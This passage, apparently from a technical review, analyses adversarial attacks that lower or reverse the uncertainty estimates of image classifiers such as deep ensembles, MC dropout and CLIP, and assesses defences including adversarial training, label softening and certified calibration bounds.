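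For each of three sizes of ResNet, the ensemble consisted of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. It was compared with three networks trained with dropout, at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and one ordinary network with dropout added only at test time. The perturbation budgets ranged from 1/255 to 8/255. Each attack took 150 steps of 0.002, enough to use the whole budget and change direction many times.

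Neither attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, but both greatly reduced uncertainty. The ensemble and the dropout used in training started with similar variance. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the ensemble's variance fell to the order of 10⁻⁶, while that of dropout fell only to about 10⁻⁴. Dropout added at test time started with a higher variance, which was harder to bring close to zero. For both kinds of dropout, the stabilising attack lowered the variance more than the attack that minimised it directly.

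Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10 with 900 from CIFAR-100. The two datasets share no classes, so every prediction on the CIFAR-100 images was wrong. As in the test by Feng and colleagues, they perturbed only the unfamiliar images and rejected the most uncertain predictions first.

Without an attack, all the methods tended to reject unfamiliar images first. As the perturbation budget grew, this tendency weakened and then reversed, so the models rejected familiar images first. At a budget of 8/255, the stabilising attack completely defeated both the ensemble and dropout added at test time. Dropout used in training was more robust, particularly to the attack on variance.

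### Why it is easy to make the members agree

Suppose every member gives one class a probability of at least 1 − η. All these probabilities lie between 1 − η and 1, so none is further than η/2 from the midpoint of that range. The variance is the mean squared distance from the average, which is never larger than the mean squared distance from any other point, including the midpoint. Therefore

variance of that probability ≤ η²/4

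If η is 0.002, the bound is 10⁻⁶. So if five members each give "dog" a probability of at least 0.998, their variance is no higher than the order of magnitude that Ledda and colleagues measured. Adding the variances of the other classes raises the bound by at most a factor of five, because each member's probabilities for those classes sum to at most η.

The same holds for mutual information, the entropy-based measure of disagreement. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because it is one part of that entropy. With two classes and an averaged confidence of 0.999, predictive entropy is 0.008 nats, so mutual information is at most 0.008 nats. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore removes the disagreement too.

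Low variance then means only that all the members are very confident in the same class. Ledda and colleagues also ran an attack that pushes the ensemble towards its most likely wrong class, and the variance again fell to about 10⁻⁶. The variance was equally low whether the attack kept the predicted class or aimed for a wrong one, so it gave no evidence that a prediction was correct.

Members can come to agree without becoming more alike. For example, suppose five members choose between "cat" and "dog", and their logits for "cat" exceed their logits for "dog" by 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3. A perturbation then shifts all five differences by the same amount.

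| Shift | Average probability of "cat" | Ensemble's confidence | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 towards "cat" | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| None | 0.978 | 0.978 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 towards "dog" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 8 towards "dog" | 0.022 | 0.978 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12 towards "dog" | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The logit differences are equally far apart in every row. The variance changes only because the softmax flattens out near probabilities of 0 and 1. A shift of 4 towards the class already predicted reduces the variance by a factor of more than 2,000. The attacker needs a shift three times as large to both change the label and get the same variance.

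Uncertainty is harder to remove where neighbouring pixels belong to different classes. Ledda and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, and whose uncertainty was estimated with dropout. Minimising the variance worked less well along the edges of objects. When they instead pushed the predictions for all pixels towards the most common class, usually the background, uncertainty fell everywhere, but the objects also disappeared from the predicted map.

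### Uncertainty rises near the boundary and then falls

The table also shows why researchers came to see high uncertainty as a sign of attack. A perturbation that changes the label from "cat" to "dog" has to pass through the region where the members are unsure and disagree most. Uncertainty is high if the attack stops just after the label changes, but if the attack continues, all the members become confident in "dog" and uncertainty falls below its original level.

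In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) measured both stages with MC dropout. They ran one version of an iterative attack that stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, and another that continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The table shows the share of images whose uncertainty was higher after the attack than before.

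| Data set | Attack stops at the boundary | Attack continues well past it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the longer attack failed to raise uncertainty for 96 per cent of the images. Its perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 2.14, compared with 0.48 for the attack that stopped early. Feinman and colleagues still concluded that uncertainty generally increases under attack, as it did under the other attacks they tried.

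Their full detector combined uncertainty with an estimate of how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUROC of 0.95 against the longer attack and 0.81 against the one that stopped at the boundary. High uncertainty cannot explain the better score against the longer attack, because uncertainty rose for so few of those images. The density estimate fell for 98.8 per cent of them, so it probably accounts for most of the detector's success.

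*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported that the predictive entropy of dropout networks could reveal adversarial images, but the attack it tested was designed to change the label without regard to the uncertainty estimate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a dropout detector caught 96 per cent of the images produced by two simple attacks on MNIST, with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms. However, an attack designed to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once evaded the detector 98 per cent of the time. According to Ledda and colleagues, this attack needed a notably large perturbation, as one would expect, since it has to move the image far past the decision boundary.

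Whether uncertainty rises or falls can also depend on the measure. Smith and Gal trained a ResNet with dropout in its final layers to tell cats from dogs and attacked it with an iterative method that changed 90 per cent of the labels. They then tested how well each measure separated the attacked images from ordinary and noisy ones. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, meaning that the attacked image had lower entropy than the unattacked one in 93 per cent of pairs. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73, so it was usually higher for the attacked image. It may have done better than entropy because many natural photographs were ambiguous, which raises entropy without causing much disagreement. The attack did not target mutual information, however, so this result does not show how well the measure would detect an attack that did.

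The older assumption persists in recent work. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rose sharply on photographs of faces altered by standard label-changing attacks, and called the increase a reliable signal for flagging anomalous inputs. The finding supports using it this way only against attackers who ignore the uncertainty estimate.

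Attacks can lower a model's uncertainty even when they are not designed to, as results for CLIP show. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran three label-changing attacks on it, each with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. On most of the 16 data sets they tested, predictive entropy fell along with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped from 88.0 per cent to between 2.5 and 9.9 per cent, depending on the attack.

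One likely reason such a small budget is enough is that CLIP computes its logits by dividing the similarity between image and text by a learned temperature, which can be as low as 0.01. At that value, a change of 0.04 in the difference between two similarities shifts the logit difference by 4, enough to turn an even split between two classes into 98 per cent confidence. The perturbation can therefore move an image across the decision boundary from one confident prediction to another. CLIP is a single network, so these results concern predictive entropy and not disagreement.

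### Why the verdicts on ensembles differ

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) found that ensembles resisted attack better than a single network, while Ledda and colleagues (2023) found that they resisted it worse than dropout. These findings can both be true because the experiments tested different things.

| | 2021 experiments | 2023 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble compared with | A single network | MC dropout and DUQ |
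| Measure under attack | Confidence of the averaged prediction | Variance and entropy |
| Attacker's aim | Put wrong predictions above correct ones | Lower the uncertainty |
| Gradient steps | One, shortened if the label changed | 150 (10 for DUQ) |
| Budget with full access, in grey levels | 0.01 to 1.3 | 1 to 8 |

The 2023 experiments did not include a plain single network, so they do not show that an ensemble is less robust than one of its members. Comparing variances would not test this, because a single network makes only one prediction per image and its variance is always zero, whether or not the image is attacked. The comparison would have to use entropy or confidence instead.

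The findings are consistent where the perturbation budgets overlap, since the ensemble's ranking had already collapsed at 1.3 grey levels in the 2021 results. Ledda and colleagues did not test the much smaller budgets at which the ensemble's advantage had been clearest.

Attacks with these two aims also do different kinds of harm. Suppose an attack lowers the variance to 10⁻⁷ on every correct prediction and to 10⁻⁵ on every wrong one. A system that accepts any prediction with variance below 10⁻³ then accepts all the errors, even though every wrong prediction still has higher variance than every correct one. The fall in average variance on CIFAR-10 images therefore does not show how the ranking changed.

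The gap between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ also looks larger than it is, because variance is a squared quantity. The standard deviation across networks is 0.1 percentage points for the ensemble and 1 point for dropout. Suppose half the networks give a class a probability of 1 and the other half 0.998. The variance is then 10⁻⁶ and the mutual information 0.0007 nats. If the other half give 0.98 instead, the variance is a hundred times higher, at 10⁻⁴, but the mutual information is only ten times higher, at 0.007 nats. In both cases the averaged prediction is at least 99 per cent confident.

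Raw variances from different methods are not on a common scale either. Dropout at a rate of 0.3 after every layer disturbs the network on every pass, so some variance may remain even on clear, familiar images. A variance of 10⁻⁴ might be unusually high for an ensemble but normal for dropout. This difference in scale cannot explain the whole result, though, because the two methods started at similar levels and dropout also did better in the rejection test, which depends only on how each method ranks its own predictions.

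The randomness of MC dropout probably explains part of the remaining difference. An ensemble is fixed, so the attacker computes gradients through the same five networks that will later classify the image. To make them agree on ten classes, the attacker has to control 50 probabilities and can adjust 3,072 input values. MC dropout switches off different units in each run. Ledda and colleagues computed their perturbations on samples of 30 thinned networks and measured the variance on 100, so the perturbation had to work on networks that had not been used to compute it.

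Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analysed attacks on stochastic networks like these. They showed that an attack gets stronger when it uses more random samples, but that more samples cannot fully remove the effect of randomness. The number of samples used for prediction does not affect robustness. Some of dropout's advantage should therefore be real if the attacker cannot predict which units will be off, though an attack with 30 samples may still exaggerate that advantage.

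The attack on DUQ took ten steps of 0.001, so it could change each pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, even when the budget was larger. Ledda and colleagues noticed that accuracy in DUQ's rejection test did not fall to zero at larger budgets, and suggested that this was because DUQ assigns higher uncertainty to unfamiliar images. The limit on the attack could also explain the result.

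A fair comparison would attack a single network, a dropout network and ensembles of several sizes, all with the same architecture and similar accuracy. Each attack should run until extra steps no longer strengthen it, and the attack on dropout should use enough samples that adding more has little further effect. Ledda and colleagues expect ensembles of more than five members to help, though they would take more computation. They trained only one ensemble for each size of ResNet, so their results do not show how much robustness varies from one ensemble to another.

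One could compare the methods on a common scale by setting each method's threshold to reject, for example, 5 per cent of clean familiar images, and then counting how many perturbed unfamiliar images it accepts. Each variance would then be compared only with others from the same method. The test should also include attacks that raise uncertainty, since a method that resists attacks that lower it may still be vulnerable to those that raise it.

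Another useful test would be to perturb an image so that five networks agree on it, then measure the disagreement among five new networks trained in the same way. If the new networks also agreed, the cause would be a weakness that all such networks share. If they disagreed, the ensemble's main problem would be that the attacker knew its members, and some randomness might help. Smith and Gal trained a small ensemble of dropout networks on MNIST, each from a different random start. The ensemble was confident about meaningless images less often than a single dropout network was, but they did not test it under attack.

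## Adversarial training and certified bounds as defences

Diversity training tried to make the gradients of ensemble members differ, whereas adversarial training tries to make each network respond less to any small perturbation. In its usual form, it replaces every training image with the perturbed version that gives the current network the highest loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower that loss:

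minimise, over the weights, the average of max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y), with every entry of δ at most ε in size

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training also protects the uncertainty estimate. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant protection in the one adversarially trained network they tested. Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network that resists misclassification also limits how much an attacker can change its uncertainty.

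Both results come from single networks. Galil and El-Yaniv left adversarial training out of their ensembles, although the original recipe included it, to avoid favouring ensembles over other methods. The adversarially trained ensembles that Zeng and colleagues attacked with unfamiliar images are therefore still a rare test of adversarial training and ensembling together.

### A network trained for accuracy

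Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a method that Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. The table compares this network's AURC, multiplied by 1,000, with that of an ordinary EfficientNetB0.

| Attacker | ε | Ordinary network | AdvProp network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Substitute models | 0.0005 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
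| Substitute models | 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Substitute models | 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| Full access | 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Full access | 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| Full access | 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

The finding of "no significant protection" applies only to the largest budget for each kind of attacker. With full access at ε = 0.0005, the attack raised AURC by 222 for the ordinary network and by 71, to 144.7, for the AdvProp network. The AdvProp figure is between those for ensembles of five and ten ResNet50 networks at the same budget (154.8 and 133.7), though the architectures differ. At ε = 0.005, both networks were within five points of their worst possible AURC (558 for the ordinary network and 574 for the less accurate AdvProp network).

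Xie and colleagues trained with perturbations of one to four grey levels, or about 0.004 to 0.016, but the clearest protection against an attacker with full access came when the attack was limited to perturbations far smaller than these. This does not fit well with Galil and El-Yaniv's suspicion that adversarial training uses perturbations too large to help against their much smaller ones.

Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp to raise accuracy on ordinary images, which adversarial training usually reduces. In their test, standard adversarial training lowered the accuracy of an EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet from 81.7 to 78.2 per cent. They blamed batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so a single set of normalisation layers suits neither. AdvProp trains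 on both kinds of image with shared weights but separate normalisation layers, and discards the layers for perturbed images before the network is used.

The remaining network combines weights trained partly on perturbed images with normalisation layers trained only on clean ones. Training never required this combination to withstand an attack. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also distinguishes AdvProp from ordinary adversarial training, which sacrifices clean accuracy for robustness. The 2021 result is therefore evidence about AdvProp but only weak evidence about adversarial training in general.

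The comparison may not even isolate the effect of AdvProp, because the two networks may have differed in other parts of their training. Xie and colleagues reported that AdvProp made every size of EfficientNet more accurate, but Galil and El-Yaniv's AdvProp network was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

The theorem of Ledda and colleagues concerns two classes, A and B, and a data set so large that the only uncertainty left is the ambiguity of the images themselves. Let z be the true probability of A for an image and α the probability that the network gives it. Ordinary training minimises

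−z ln α − (1 − z) ln(1 − α)

which is lowest at α = z, so the ideal network is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the true class by β. The loss becomes

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

Setting its derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1), or equivalently

α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½)

Adversarial training therefore moves the probability towards one half. If z is 0.95 and β is 0.1, the network's best prediction is 0.86, and its entropy on the clean image is 0.40 nats instead of 0.20. The theorem shows that the adversarially trained network's entropy on a clean image is never lower than the ordinary network's.

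This result applies to clean images, so Ledda and colleagues need two further arguments to conclude that the uncertainty is robust. An attacker who wants to maximise entropy must move the image to the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder. An attacker who wants low entropy must start from a higher value.

Neither argument is conclusive. A two-class network that never changes its label can be pushed to a confidence of 0.51, where its entropy is 0.6929 nats and the maximum is 0.6931. With ten classes, the label can stay the same at a confidence of 0.2, where the entropy is 2.26 nats and the maximum is 2.30. The higher starting point helps only if the acceptance threshold stays the same. An operator who adjusts the threshold to suit a less confident network gives up some of that advantage.

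The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which no change to the weights would help, and that β is the same for both classes. Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide, not a final theory. The theorem leaves out disagreement between networks because unlimited data would remove that part of the uncertainty.

The theorem also does not guarantee that images keep their ranking by confidence. If β differs between images, adversarial training can reorder them even without an attack. For example, an image with z = 0.99 and β = 0.3 gets a probability of 0.70, while a more ambiguous image with z = 0.8 and β = 0.05 gets 0.77.

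### How far attacks moved 23 robust networks

Ledda and colleagues took 15 CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attack. They perturbed 8,000 images from each data set with 150-step attacks, once to raise the predictive entropy and once to lower it. The maximum perturbation was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An image's uncertainty span is the difference between the two resulting entropies.

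The table shows six of the networks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under label-changing attacks. The last three columns give a signed calibration error, which is positive when the network is underconfident and negative when it is overconfident.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) | Error, confidence lowered | Error, no attack | Error, confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
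| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.20 |

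Entropy can reach 2.30 nats with ten classes and 6.91 with 1,000, so the mean spans in the table cover 15 to 40 per cent of the possible range. One CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues marked it as unreliable because the network's design hides useful gradients from an attacker.

The experiment does not include a network without adversarial training for comparison. Ledda and colleagues refer instead to their 2023 attacks, which completely defeated undefended models on unfamiliar images. Those results make it plausible that adversarial training helps, but they do not measure how much.

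If their main claim is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should also have smaller spans. Across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 networks, the published figures give a rank correlation of only 0.44 between the two. The ResNet-18 with the smallest reliable span has one of the lowest robust accuracies. Underconfidence on clean images predicts a small span much better, with a rank correlation of 0.84. On ImageNet, with only eight networks, the two correlations are about equal (0.55 and 0.58).

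Ledda and colleagues also mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 unfamiliar ones and attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions. Without an attack, six wide networks detected new classes from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. At a budget of 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.64 to 0.68 for five of the networks and to 0.35 for the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table. The five still ranked the images better than chance, which undefended networks had failed to do under a similar attack.

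The attack did less damage when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but five of the six networks already had a low AUROC, between 0.60 and 0.78, on unperturbed digits. These scores were low even though digits look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10.

### Stable confidence can be badly calibrated

Of the 23 networks, 21 were underconfident on clean images. The ResNet-18 classified 85.7 per cent of the images correctly with a mean confidence of only about 47 per cent, judging by its signed error. Its uncertainty hardly changed under attack, but its confidence was 39 percentage points below its accuracy even on clean images.

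In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks under four attacks that change confidence but keep the predicted label. They measured ECE with an equal number of predictions in each bin. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small ResNet with an attack budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet figures below used a ResNet50 at 2/255.

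| Network | ECE, no attack | ECE, worst of four attacks | ECE, confidence in the prediction raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.119 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.037 | 0.472 | 0.237 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.009 |

On ImageNet, the worst attack raised ECE by 0.05 with adversarial training and by 0.44 without it, so the training was clearly worthwhile if attacks are likely. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated on clean images than the ordinary network was under attack. Raising confidence improved the calibration of both adversarially trained networks, as expected if they were underconfident.

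Temperature scaling could correct much of this underconfidence, but it would also let an attacker change the entropy more. Suppose a two-class network has a logit difference of 0.85 on an image, which gives a confidence of 0.70, and an attacker can shift the difference by 0.4 either way. The attacker can then vary the entropy over a range of 0.14 nats. Dividing the logits by a temperature of one third raises the confidence to 0.93, but it also triples the attacker's shift and widens the entropy range to 0.40 nats. The small entropy span of the most underconfident networks may therefore be partly due to the small scale of their logits.

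### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Adversarial training tends to lower confidence on nearly all inputs, whereas Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) lowered it selectively in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. For each test image, they measured the shortest perturbation that changed the predicted label, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by that length. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks were most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack and almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest. The trend was the same on ImageNet, except that the group easiest to attack was fairly well calibrated.

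When each network was trained five times from different random starts, its predictions varied most between runs on the easily attacked images. Members of a deep ensemble should therefore disagree more on these images, at least before an attack.

Their training method, AR-AdaLS, softens the labels group by group. With Z classes and a softening of s, the label gives the correct class 1 − s + s/Z and every other class s/Z. With ten classes and s = 0.2, that is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the others. After each pass through the training data, the method compares confidence with accuracy on held-out images from each group:

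new label value = old label value − rate × (confidence − accuracy)

If the network is overconfident on a group, the labels for that group become softer.

Qin and colleagues combined this with five-member ensembles in two ways. They either softened the labels separately for each member, or gave every member the same labels, adjusted using the confidence and accuracy of the averaged prediction. The table gives the mean ECE on corrupted images.

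| Model | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary labels | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Single network, AR-AdaLS | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble, ordinary labels | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Ensemble, labels adjusted for each member | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| Ensemble, labels adjusted for the average | 0.044 | 0.040 |

Adjusting the label softening for each member separately made the ImageNet ensemble worse than one trained with ordinary labels. Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem with temperature scaling. Adjusting the softening for the members' average avoids this problem, but the gain over simpler methods is modest. An ensemble trained with the same softening for every image had an ECE of 0.046 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.047 on ImageNet-C.

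Qin and colleagues used true deep ensembles but did not test a defence. They trained only on clean images, used attacks only to sort those images, and did not measure calibration under attack. Softer labels may make a network less confident about easily attacked images without making those images harder to attack.

### Ranking errors under attack

In July 2026, Sournac and colleagues examined whether the outputs of adversarially trained networks still indicate which predictions are wrong. They trained single networks with six existing methods and one of their own, keeping the architecture, data augmentation and training budget the same. They then used AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks by Croce and Hein, to try to change the predicted labels with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

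Their main measure is AUGRC, a relative of AURC. At each acceptance threshold, it takes the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong, and then averages over the thresholds. Lower is better. If r is the error rate and AUROC is the probability that a correct prediction ranks above a wrong one,

AUGRC = r²/2 + r(1 − r)(1 − AUROC)

The first term depends only on accuracy, so a method can improve AUGRC even if it ranks its errors less well. The last column of the table gives the AUROC calculated with this formula from the published CIFAR-10 averages for a WideResNet with basic augmentation.

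| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack (×100) | Implied AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 0.97 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT penalise differences between a model's predictions on clean and perturbed copies of an image. Both gave higher accuracy under attack than basic adversarial training but ranked errors less well. This result supports the central claim of Sournac and colleagues.

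The implied AUROCs are too high to support their further claim that uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions under attack. The practical difficulty is that nearly half of the predictions are wrong. With a different augmentation, a system that tolerated a 5 per cent risk could accept only 26 per cent of TRADES-AWP's predictions under attack and 23 per cent of IKL-AT's, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed it to accept more than half.

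In the paper's own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α_c of a Dirichlet distribution, and the predicted probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Evidence of 7, 0 and 0 gives parameters of 8, 1 and 1 and probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Evidence of 79, 9 and 9 gives parameters of 80, 10 and 10 and the same probabilities, although the total evidence is 97 instead of 7.

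During training, EV-AT searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of these parameters and penalises the change. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, no class probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, this factor is 1.22, so a probability of 0.7 would stay above 0.57. Training encourages a small ρ but does not guarantee one for a new image.

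EV-AT averaged an accuracy of 71.8 per cent and an AUGRC of 6.5 across clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation. TRADES-AWP, the best older method on this trade-off, averaged 70.3 per cent and 7.7. Some of the lead comes from adversarial weight perturbation, a general technique that also disturbs the network's weights during training. Without it, EV-AT's AUGRC with one augmentation rose from 6.7 to 8.2, slightly worse than basic adversarial training's 7.9.

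The attacks in this comparison are designed to change predicted labels, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv's attack is designed to reverse the confidence ranking. A good AUGRC under AutoAttack therefore doesn't show how EV-AT would rank its errors under an uncertainty attack.

### Bounds that no attack can break

Every result so far depends on the strength of the attack used in the test. Certification replaces the attack with a mathematical bound that holds for all perturbations up to a given size. Emde and colleagues extended certification from individual predictions to calibration.

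They start from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and averages the network's outputs. A small perturbation moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the original and perturbed clouds largely overlap and their averages cannot differ much. Let p be the smoothed confidence, σ the standard deviation of the noise, R the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation allowed, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The simplest bound is then

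Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) ≤ confidence after the perturbation ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

If p is 0.9 and R is half of σ, the confidence must stay between 0.78 and 0.96. If R equals σ, the interval widens to 0.61–0.99. More noise gives narrower intervals but makes the images harder to classify.

A worst-case Brier score follows directly. Emde and colleagues use a version that compares only the confidence in the predicted class with 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They apply it only to predictions whose label is also certified not to change. The worst an attacker can do is move each correct prediction to the bottom of its interval, l, and each wrong one to the top, u:

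worst Brier score = average of (1 − l)² over correct predictions and u² over wrong ones

A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and an interval from 0.7 to 0.97 contributes a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 normally and (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 at worst. A wrong prediction with the same confidence and interval contributes 0.9² = 0.81 normally and 0.97² ≈ 0.94 at worst.

The worst ECE is harder to find, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose three correct predictions and one wrong one share a bin, and each confidence can lie anywhere from 0.61 to 0.69. Moving the correct ones down and the wrong one up gives a mean confidence of 0.63, which is 0.12 below the accuracy of 0.75. Moving all four down widens the gap to 0.14. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins. Their result is approximate and may fall below the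 true maximum, so unlike the Brier bound, it is not a guarantee.

The table compares adversarial training for smoothed CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial calibration training, a further stage in which Emde and colleagues train on perturbations chosen to increase the calibration error. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius.

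| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst Brier, adversarial training | Worst Brier, calibration training | Approximate worst ECE, adversarial training | Approximate worst ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 | 0.107 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 | 0.209 | 0.493 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 | 0.249 | 0.564 | 0.471 |

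A model that always reported a confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 on this measure, however its images were perturbed. The bound for ordinary adversarial training is already above 0.25 at a radius of 0.5. Calibration training keeps the bound just below 0.25 even at a radius of 1, but at that radius little more than a third of the images are certified to be labelled correctly.

These radii are Euclidean, so they are not directly comparable with a per-pixel budget. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.5 changes every value by about 2.3 grey levels and a radius of 1 by about 4.6, while the common budget of 8/255 allows eight. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so a radius of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each by only about a sixth of a grey level. At that radius, the worst-case Brier score had already about doubled for the lightly smoothed ImageNet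 networks but had risen by less than half for the more heavily smoothed ones. Calibration training improved the ImageNet results by only 1 to 2 per cent.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, with a 0.001 probability of error, by running each network on 100,000 noisy copies of every photograph, which is about 50 million runs per network. The numerical search for the worst ECE took only minutes, and the new attacks made training about 3 per cent slower.

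Emde and colleagues certified only single networks, but the same bound would hold for an ensemble's averaged prediction, because an average of probabilities lies between 0 and 1. The simple bound depends only on the smoothed confidence and on R/σ, so an ensemble of five networks with the same confidence as a single network would get the same interval. It would need five times as many runs, about 250 million for the same 500 photographs.

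Certifying disagreement would require a separate interval for each member's predicted probability. If all five intervals for a class overlap, the certificate cannot rule out a perturbation that makes the members agree exactly on that class. It can guarantee some disagreement only if at least two of the intervals do not overlap. For example, if three members are certified to give "cat" at least 0.8 and the other two at most 0.3, the variance for that class is at least 0.06.
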